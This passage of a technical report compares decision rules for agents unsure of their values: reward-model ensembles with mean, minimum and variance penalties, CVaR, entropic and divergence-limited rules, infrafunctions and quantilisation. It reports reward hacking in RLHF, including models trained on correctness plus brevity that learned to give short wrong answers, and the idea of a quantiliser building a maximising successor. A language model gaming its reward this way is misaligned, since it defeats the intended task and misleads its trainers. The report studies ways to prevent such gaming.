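At ρ = 0.5, five models leave 60% of a single model's error variance, and any number of models leaves more than 50%. If the errors have light tails, the rating of the best of K responses exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from a constant offset. Going from 32 responses to 12,500 raises this limit by only 65%. Such a slowly growing limit would not hold for heavy-tailed errors, like those El-Mhamdi and Hoang study.

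Ordinary testing may miss the problem because search selects responses from the top of the rating distribution. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyses an optimiser that generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest rating. The effect of adding one more response on expected true quality depends on how quality varies near the 1 − 1/N quantile of the rating. A reward model that is reliable up to the 99th percentile is therefore good enough for a search of 20 responses, but that reliability is little evidence about how it would perform in a search of 10,000.

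### Minimum and softer rules on the same reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of these rules. The researchers trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for the true utility function and labelled the training data. In one condition, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They combined the five models' ratings by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

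In the first experiment, the optimiser chose the best of up to 12,500 responses. With noisy labels, true quality eventually declined as the number of responses grew when the ensemble scored them by the mean. It did not decline when the ensemble used the minimum or a variance penalty. The ensembles ended up about 30% better than a single reward model when labels were clean, and up to about 75% better when they were noisy.

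Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, was a harder test. Over 3,000 training steps, the minimum and the variance penalty each reduced the decline in true quality but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the decline without visibly reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

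With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models' ratings grew about 2.5-fold when the language model was trained on their mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. The larger growth shows that training on the mean had led the language model towards responses that some reward models overrated.

The minimum did about as well as the softer rule here, but it has done worse elsewhere. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that *Helping or Herding?* reports cases in which it did worse than the mean because the ensemble was too small or its members were too similar. They attribute this to the information lost by ignoring every rating but the lowest. The variance penalty has a different defect: it can give a score below the lowest rating. With Coste and colleagues' preferred multiplier of 0.5, ratings of 20, 20,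 20, 20 and 0 give a score of −16, which no reweighting of the five models could produce. CVaR avoids both defects, but Coste and colleagues did not test it.

Afrin and Shihab ran a similar comparison on grade-school mathematics problems, where responses can be checked against an exact answer. A small language model wrote up to 32 responses to each problem, and five judges rated them. They compared the plain mean with five other rules for selecting from 32 responses, including the minimum and a penalty for uncertainty. None of the five selected clearly better or worse responses than the mean. Their shares of correct answers differed from the mean's by −0.025 to +0.008, and every confidence interval included zero. Four of the five overstated the quality of their selections more than the mean did; the exception was a weighted average that allowed for correlated errors.

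This was a weak test of pessimism because the language model solved only 3% of the problems on a typical attempt, 59% of the problems had no correct response to select, and 32 responses is a small search. The result still suggests that a minimum is not automatically better than a mean when the optimiser is weak and the judges make similar mistakes.

In a more demanding experiment, *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) compared a mean, a minimum and two softer rules over the course of training. The experiment trained language models on medical questions, with 5 to 17 grading criteria for each answer. These criteria are separate objectives, not rival hypotheses about one utility function, but combining them poses a similar problem. Unlike a minimum, a mean lets clear writing make up for missing information.

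The softer rules were a variance penalty and a *soft minimum*, a version of the entropic rule that gives more weight to lower-scoring criteria. The researchers trained models of three sizes, measured in billions of parameters, with five runs per rule, and tested them on a separate set of 5,000 medical questions. The table gives the average score at each run's best checkpoint and after all 300 training steps.

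| Rule | 3 billion: best | Final | 7 billion: best | Final | 14 billion: best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Minimum | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Soft minimum | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| Variance penalty | 0.172 | 0.023 | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |

The rules' scores differed much more at the end of training than at their best checkpoints. For the largest models, continued training reduced the score from its best by 80% under the mean, 35% under the minimum and 15% under the soft minimum. At every model size, the final score was higher under the minimum than under the mean, and highest of the three under the soft minimum. The variance penalty was less consistent. Its final score was the highest of the four rules at 7 billion parameters and the lowest at 3 billion.

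The soft minimum had one advantage in this comparison, because its degree of pessimism could be tuned and the hard minimum has no such setting. Montero and colleagues chose the degree using the 7-billion-parameter models' results on the same medical task, favouring settings that still performed well at the end of training. But the soft minimum also ended ahead at the other two model sizes, where they used the same setting unchanged.

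They then added random errors to the judge's verdicts on one criterion to test how each rule responds to a faulty one. The faulty criterion had 2.1 times an equal share of the influence on training under the hard minimum, and 1.2 times under the soft minimum. A false hypothesis in a hard credible set can dominate an agent's choices in the same way. CVaR would limit each criterion's influence on any answer to 1/α times its share, or twice its share at α = 0.5.

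The softer the rule, however, the more room an optimiser has to satisfy an easy objective and neglect a hard one. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems using the sum of two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. The models learned to guess. One gave an eight-token wrong answer to a question about remainders that a model trained only for correctness had solved in 205 tokens. Reducing the weight on brevity delayed the guessing but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

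In a simplified model of training, the easy reward is always available and the hard one is not. Any rule that treats the two rewards alike, and gives more credit for one success than for none, provably leads in this model to the behaviour that favours the easy reward eventually, wherever training starts. The theorem does not apply to the minimum, because the minimum gives no credit for a single success.

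CVaR over two equally weighted rewards escapes the theorem only if α is at most one half, where it equals the minimum. At α = 0.75, for example, a short wrong answer scores 1/3, and the theorem applies. The minimum is still not a solution, because in the same model it scores the two behaviours equally and so gives no reason to prefer correctness. If no answer can be both short and correct, it gives no guidance at all.

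Li and colleagues solve the problem by giving credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. A model with four billion parameters trained this way solved 58% of the test problems within four attempts, compared with 22% when trained on the sum of the rewards. Its answers were 44% shorter than those of a model trained for correctness alone. To decide which reward to trust, they briefly train on each one and pick the one that changes the model's behaviour least, which was correctness in every setting they tested. An agent unsure of its values would need a comparable reason to trust one hypothesis above the others, and neither posterior weight nor pessimism gives it one.

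## Softer rules that respond differently to higher stakes

Under CVaR or a hard credible set, an agent that prefers a gamble to doing nothing still prefers it at a thousand times the scale, because both rules are scale-invariant. Some other rules become more cautious as the stakes rise. Others keep the posterior unchanged and limit how selectively the agent can choose its actions.

### The entropic rule

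CVaR lets the adversary reweight the posterior freely up to a cap. The *entropic rule* has no cap, but it charges the adversary for every departure from the posterior. The charge depends on the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the new weights q from the posterior weights p,

D(q, p) = Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i),

which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The score of an action is

score(a) = the minimum over q of [Σ q_i u_i(a) + D(q, p)/θ].

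The parameter θ > 0 sets the degree of caution. When θ is close to zero, the penalty for reweighting is very large, so the score is close to the posterior mean.

To find the minimum, let Z be the posterior mean of exp(−θu), that is, Z = Σ p_i exp(−θ u_i(a)), and let

q*_i = p_i exp(−θ u_i(a)) / Z.

Taking logarithms and solving for the utility gives u_i(a) = (ln p_i − ln q*_i − ln Z)/θ. With this substitution, the quantity to minimise becomes

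D(q, q*)/θ − (ln Z)/θ.

The first term is zero when q equals q* and positive otherwise, so

score(a) = −(1/θ) ln Σ p_i exp(−θ u_i(a)).

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, the economists Hansen and Sargent derive the same formula for a decision-maker who doubts a prior over statistical models. The worst-case weights q* are the original weights tilted exponentially towards low utility.

In the four-hypothesis example with θ = 0.1, Bold scores 4.66, Mixed 4.16 and Cautious 2, so the agent picks Bold. If all of Bold's utilities double, its score falls to −5.95, and the agent picks Mixed. The table shows what happens to Bold when its original utilities are multiplied by t.

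| | t = 0.1 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.8 | 8 | 16 | 80 |
| Entropic score, θ = 0.1 | 0.79 | 4.66 | −5.95 | −164.9 |
| Minimum over H1 to H4 | −2 | −20 | −40 | −200 |
| H4's weight in the worst case | 4% | 35% | 90% | Almost 100% |

The rule almost matches the posterior mean at low stakes and approaches the full minimum at high stakes, because the utilities grow with the stakes while the penalty for a given reweighting stays the same. The adversary can always put all the weight on H4 for a penalty of ln(1/0.03)/0.1, or 35.1 points. Bold's score is therefore at most 35.1 points above its utility under H4, and this gap becomes smaller relative to the utilities as they grow.

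An agent that could choose the scale t of Bold would set it to about 0.92. Under CVaR at α = 0.25, it would instead make t as large as possible.

The same effect is easier to see when an action's utility is normally distributed. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, the entropic score is μ − θσ²/2 (QuantEcon's lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty*). Doubling the stakes doubles the mean but quadruples the deduction, θσ²/2. CVaR deducts a multiple of σ, so its deduction only doubles.

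The rule also divides resources differently between H4 and the other hypotheses in the earlier problem. If utility equals the number of units received and θ = 0.1, an agent with R units gives H4 nothing when R is below about 35, but gives it 33% of the units when R is 100 and 48% when R is 1,000. CVaR at α = 0.10 gives H4 nothing at any R.

### What the entropic rule costs

The argument about H4 applies to any hypothesis:

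score(a) ≤ u_i(a) + (1/θ) ln(1/p_i).

So any hypothesis with positive weight can almost rule out an option by itself once the stakes are high enough, and the weight enters only through its logarithm. The next table shows how large Bold's loss under H4 must be before Bold scores below Cautious.

| Weight of H4 | Entropic rule, θ = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 26 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 60 | 295 |
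| 0.000001 | 129 | About 300,000 |

The entropic rule allows a larger loss than CVaR at H4's actual weight, but a far smaller one when H4 has a one-in-a-million probability. Armstrong's objection to the minimum therefore applies again at high stakes. Even a hypothesis as improbable as each of his trillion trillion candidate variables can keep an action's score within 553 points of the utility that hypothesis assigns to the action. That margin gives little protection against the hypothesis if the stakes run to thousands of points.

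A defender can answer that nobody knows whether a rare hypothesis deserves a weight of one in a million or one in a billion, so a very high-stakes decision should not depend much on the difference. This answer is more convincing for a danger like lava, which an engineer has some reason to expect, than for contrived functions, which anyone can invent in unlimited numbers.

Another objection is that the same θ can lead to bold or timid choices depending on the arbitrary unit of utility, because multiplying every utility by t has the same effect on the ranking of actions as multiplying θ by t. But any rule that treats high stakes differently has to define what counts as high. Hansen and Sargent suggest inspecting the worst-case weights, although they do not regard these weights as beliefs. An engineer who finds a 90% weight on H4 absurd can lower θ.

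Strzalecki (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, proposes measuring the parameter θ from people's choices in Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiment. The first urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. Suppose winning is worth 10 and losing 0, and a person gives red and black equal weight for the second urn. A bet on the first urn is worth 5. A bet on the second scores 3.80 at θ = 0.1, so a person who values the first bet 1.20 more than the second has θ = 0.1.

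The experiment also answers the objection that the entropic rule is just an expected-utility rule. Because the logarithm is increasing, ranking actions by their entropic score is the same as ranking them by the posterior mean of −exp(−θ u_i(a)), which is a weighted sum with fixed weights, as Armstrong would prefer. Strzalecki shows that if no events have agreed probabilities, nobody can distinguish distrust of the weights from ordinary risk aversion. Known chances make the two distinguishable, because the entropic rule averages over the known urn's balls before it applies the exponential and so deducts nothing for that risk.

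Dividing a large gamble into small ones can also mislead the agent. Suppose it faces the same three actions twice, and the same hypothesis is true both times. If it scores each decision separately, it picks Bold twice, which amounts to Bold at double stakes. As a single plan, choosing Bold twice scores −5.95, while choosing Mixed twice scores 7.56. Scoring whole plans fixes this, but the agent then has to anticipate its later decisions.

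### A limit on divergence instead of a penalty

The entropic rule and the report's two main rules belong to a family that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, derive from axioms about choice. Each member scores an action by

the minimum over q of [Σ q_i u_i(a) + c(q)],

where c(q) is the adversary's cost for using the weights q. Charging D(q, p)/θ gives the entropic rule. If c is zero on some set of distributions and infinite elsewhere, the result is a worst case over that set, as with CVaR and the hard-set rule.

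A *divergence limit* is also all-or-nothing. The adversary may use any weights with D(q, p) ≤ κ without penalty, and no others. Since the permitted weights do not depend on the utilities, doubling the utilities doubles the score. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that for a broad class of limits, the amount uncertainty adds to an expected loss grows in proportion to the stakes.

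A limit on divergence and a penalty for it can still produce the same worst-case weights for a single action. At θ = 0.1, the penalty gives worst-case weights for Bold that have a divergence of 0.62 from the posterior, and a limit of κ = 0.62 gives the same weights. Bold's average utility under these weights is −1.54. The entropic score is higher because it adds the penalty of 6.20. If Bold's utilities double, the limit leaves H4's weight at 35% and the score becomes −3.07, while the penalty raises H4's weight to 90%.

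QuantEcon illustrates this with plans for consumption in two possible states. One can tune a limit and a penalty to give the same trade-offs at one plan, but the preferences differ elsewhere, most noticeably near a fully hedged plan, where the person consumes the same in both states. A limit makes the person averse to even tiny departures from such a plan, while a penalty barely changes how they value those departures. Similarly, if the alternative to Bold is a certain utility of zero, an agent with κ = 0.62 refuses Bold at every scale, however small, while the entropic agent accepts it up to about t = 1.6.

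With κ = ln(1/α), the limit gives *entropic value-at-risk*, which *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) describes, along with CVaR, as a standard example of a coherent risk measure. Entropic value-at-risk is never less cautious than CVaR at the same α. CVaR lets no weight rise by more than a factor of 1/α, so no logarithm in D exceeds ln(1/α), and neither does D, which is their average. The adversary therefore has every option that CVaR allows, and usually more. For Bold at α = 0.10, entropic value-at-risk is −14.2, while CVaR is −2.5.

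The difference is greatest for improbable hypotheses, because a limit on average divergence does not cap the increase in any one weight. At α = 0.10, the adversary can give a one-in-a-million hypothesis about 20% of the weight under this limit, compared with at most 0.001% under CVaR.

With infinitely many hypotheses, this freedom can make the rule useless. Suppose that, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, hypothesis n has weight 1/2^n and gives an action a utility of −n². The posterior mean is −6, and CVaR at any α is at least −6/α. But the entropic score is minus infinity for every θ, and so is the worst case under every positive divergence limit. *What's in a ball?* (2015) makes this objection to the Kullback-Leibler divergence for heavy-tailed distributions, because even an arbitrarily small limit admits implausible models with infinite expected values.

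One reply is to use a different divergence that penalizes large increases in weight more heavily. *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence* (2020) proves that limits on a class of divergences give coherent risk measures, so the choice of divergence is open. CVaR is an extreme case. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that it corresponds to a divergence that is zero when the ratio of new to old weight is at most 1/α and infinite above that.

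Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, start with a family of models for how data arise and use a posterior over those models to build two sets of distributions. The first set contains every distribution within a given divergence of the posterior's average prediction. This set fails for a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, because the average prediction has tails that are too heavy. The second set contains every distribution whose average divergence from the individual models, weighted by the posterior, is within a given limit, which avoids the problem for many standard models.

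In a stock-ordering problem, these methods gave better combinations of average cost and variance than an earlier Bayesian method when the computer drew few samples. On real portfolio data, they were faster and about as robust. Since these sets contain distributions of data rather than value hypotheses, the results apply to uncertain values only by analogy. An agent that used such a limit would still be scale-invariant.

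An engineer also has to choose the size of the limit. Gotoh and colleagues warn that conventional confidence levels such as 95% have no particular connection to good performance. They suggest solving the problem at many sizes, plotting each solution's expected loss against the sensitivity of that loss to small errors in the model, and looking for the point where further protection raises the expected loss sharply.

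### Sets that grow with the stakes

A hard set can respond to stakes too. Brian Hill, a philosopher and decision theorist, has proposed that more important decisions should rest on beliefs that the decision-maker holds with more confidence. In his model, the decision-maker has a nested family of sets of probability distributions, and holds a belief with more confidence if it is true of every distribution in a larger set. Higher stakes require using a larger set.

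For value hypotheses, the simplest version raises the required coverage β as t increases, for example by setting β = 1 − 0.05/t. At t = 1, β is 95%, so S leaves out H4 and the agent picks Bold. At t = 2, β is 97.5%, so S includes H4 and the agent picks Cautious. CVaR can respond the same way. With α = 0.25/t, the agent picks Bold at t = 1 but switches to Cautious once t exceeds about 1.36.

These versions depend less on the exact size of a distant loss than the entropic rule does, because the stakes affect only which hypotheses count or how much of the tail to average. But they require a definition of the stakes, and under some definitions, adding an action that the agent would never take can change its choice. For example, suppose t is the largest loss that any available action could cause, divided by 20. Adding an action worth −40 under every hypothesis then doubles t, and the agent switches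 from Bold to Cautious.

Measuring the stakes separately for each action would prevent a useless third action from affecting the comparison between two others. However, Bold might then be evaluated against H4 while a milder action is not, which removes the hard set's simple guarantee that every action is evaluated against the same hypotheses. Raising the coverage also does not remove the sudden drop in Bold's score when H4 enters S.

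### Concave scores and infrafunctions

The coherent rules and the entropic rule all reward hedging. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, an essay on the design of agents, shows that a score with this property needs little else to be a worst case.

The theorem is about scores for randomised actions, which are probability distributions over actions. A score is *concave* if a mixture of two randomised actions always scores at least the corresponding weighted average of their scores. If the space of actions is compact, then under a mild continuity condition every concave score equals the lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of utility functions. The essay calls such a score an *infrafunction*.

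For the hard-set rule, this set contains every mixture of the functions in S. For CVaR, it contains every mixture that the density cap permits. For the entropic rule, it contains every mixture Σ q_i u_i of functions with positive weight, each raised by the constant D(q, p)/θ. The theorem also adds every function that is at least as high as one of these everywhere, which never changes the minimum. VaR does not fit the theorem because it can penalise hedging.

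The essay mainly answers an objection to agents that randomise. Under an ordinary utility function, a randomised action is optimal only if every action it might select is also optimal. An intelligent agent would therefore gain nothing by randomising, and it would have a reason to rewrite itself if randomising might select a worse action. Under a concave score, a mixture can be strictly better than each of its parts. For example, with Demski's paperclip and staple hypotheses, an agent that judges actions by the minimum does better by tossing a coin than by committing to either.

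But the agent might change its mind after the toss. Suppose it plans to make only paperclips after heads and only staples after tails, so that the expected value under each hypothesis is 1/2, where the maximum is 1. The coin lands heads. If the agent takes the minimum again, making only paperclips scores 0 and another coin toss scores 1/2, so it would want to keep tossing forever.

The essay proposes updating each utility function to include its expected value from the branch that did not happen. After heads, the paperclip function becomes half its original value, and the staple function becomes half its original value plus the 1/2 expected from tails. Making paperclips now scores 1/2 under both functions, while tossing again scores only 1/4 under the paperclip function, so the agent keeps to its plan.

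A theorem in the essay shows that, judged from the start, this update always does at least as well as switching to any other function. But the agent must remember what it would have done in situations that never arose, and it may neglect a hypothesis in the actual world because that hypothesis would have done well in another one.

### Power means

The essay also considers whether a worst case is too pessimistic, and points out that infrafunctions include milder averages. If all utilities are positive, the *power mean* of an action is

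M_r(a) = (Σ p_i u_i(a)^r)^(1/r), for r ≤ 1 and r ≠ 0.

At r = 1 this is the posterior mean. As r falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest utility among hypotheses with positive weight. As r approaches 0, it becomes the *geometric mean*, the product of the utilities, each raised to the power of its weight. Nash's bargaining theory combines several parties' interests with the same kind of product.

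In the resource problem with linear utility, H4's share is 0.1% at r = 1/2, 3% at r = 0 and 15% at r = −1. It approaches 50% as r falls further. These shares do not depend on the amount of resources, so power means are scale-invariant as long as their zero point stays fixed.

The geometric mean has the advantage that its ranking of actions does not depend on the hypotheses sharing a unit, because multiplying all of one hypothesis's utilities by a constant multiplies every action's score by the same factor. The ranking does depend on where each hypothesis's zero is set. If any hypothesis with positive weight assigns an action zero utility, the action's score is zero, whatever utilities the other hypotheses assign it.

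This veto covers a very narrow range when the weight is small. If we measure utilities in the four-hypothesis example from −20, Bold has zero utility under H4 and scores 0. Cautious scores 22 and Mixed scores 24.4, so the agent picks Mixed. If we measure from −21 instead, Bold has a utility of 1 under H4 and scores 26.9. Mixed scores 25.4, so the agent picks Bold.

A geometric mean therefore needs a meaningful zero. In bargaining, the zero is what each party gets if there is no agreement. For an agent, it could be the utility of doing nothing, but the rule would then forbid any action that is worse than inaction under even one hypothesis, however improbable.

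### Quantilisation

The rules so far guard against errors in the posterior but let the agent pick any action. *Quantilisation* limits the choice of action instead. The agent starts with a reference distribution γ over actions, for example a model of what people would do, and samples from the best fraction q of it, ranked by a proxy for utility. At q = 0.01, it samples from the top 1%.

A quantiliser mirrors CVaR, but it caps the probabilities of actions instead of the weights of hypotheses. It can raise an action's probability by a factor of at most 1/q, and within that limit it maximises the average proxy score.

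The cap bounds expected loss without requiring a list of value hypotheses. For any loss that is never negative, the quantiliser's expected loss is at most 1/q times that of a random action from γ. If a random action from γ causes a catastrophe with probability one in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes one with probability at most one in 10,000.

Quantilisation is also a worst-case rule, as Jessica Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy showed before the essay on infrafunctions generalised the result. Suppose all the agent knows about the proxy is that its absolute error, averaged over γ, is at most ε. An adversary does the most damage by concentrating the whole error on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. The worst-case expected utility is therefore

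the agent's expected proxy score − ε × the largest factor.

For any given largest factor, the best choice is to sample from the top of the proxy's ranking, which is quantilisation.

For example, suppose γ gives equal probability to ten actions with proxy scores from 1 to 10, and ε = 0.5. Choosing the top action raises its probability tenfold, so its worst-case value is 10 − 5 = 5. Sampling equally from the top three gives 9 − 1.67 = 7.33, which is the best available. The agent should sample equally from the top six if ε rises to 2, and take the top action if ε falls to 0.05.

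The rule therefore becomes more cautious when the possible errors grow faster than the proxy scores, but not when both grow together. What the agent should do also depends on the type of error bound. The essay shows that the agent should raise an action's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold if the mean squared error is limited, but should take the best action that γ allows if the largest error is limited.

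Quantilisation depends on a good reference distribution, γ. If γ models human behaviour, useful actions that people almost never take remain rare, and the rule can make rare human mistakes up to 1/q times as likely. Quantilising n decisions separately can make a particular sequence of actions up to (1/q)^n times as likely. Sampling a whole plan at once brings this limit back to 1/q, but requires a reference distribution over whole plans.

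Another objection is that a quantiliser might build a successor that maximises the proxy. The essay's theorem on updating shows that an agent has no incentive to do this if it evaluates plans by the worst-case formula, because a maximiser would be exposed to the concentrated error. The theorem doesn't rule this out for a program that only samples from the top 1% of plans, because one of those plans might be to build a maximiser.

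### Soft optimisation with a learned error bound

Quantilisation does not specify how to choose q. Jeremy Gillen has proposed setting q according to measured reliability. His agent has a learned distribution over the utility of each policy and a bound on how well this distribution predicts true utility for policies drawn from a reference distribution. Tests on data not used in training can provide such a bound.

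The *log loss* measures error and is high when the learned distribution gives low density to the true value. The quantiliser's guarantee applies to the log loss once it is shifted to be non-negative. If the average shifted loss is at most B under the reference distribution, it is at most B/q when the agent raises no policy's probability by more than a factor of 1/q.

The agent admits every utility function that satisfies this weaker bound, then chooses the distribution over policies with the highest worst-case expected utility. The bound determines both the set of admitted functions and the amount of optimisation. Searching harder means a smaller q, which admits more functions and lowers the worst case. With B = 0.5, for instance, sampling from the top half allows an average loss of 1, while sampling from the top 10% allows 5, so the true values may typically have less than 1% of the highest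 possible density.

Unlike a credible set, this set changes size depending on what the agent intends to do. It contains only functions that are plausible under the learned distribution when the intended behaviour is familiar, but almost any function when the behaviour is unusual. In Gillen's simulated examples, the best distribution sometimes excluded the policies with the highest estimated utility because those estimates were too noisy, whereas an ordinary quantiliser would have kept those policies.

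The guarantee depends on the bound being correct for the reference distribution. Engineers can check this more easily than a posterior's weights on hypotheses about unfamiliar situations, because they can sample ordinary policies and have people evaluate them. But if useful plans are very rare in the reference distribution, finding them requires a small q, and the bound must then be extremely tight to guarantee anything about them.
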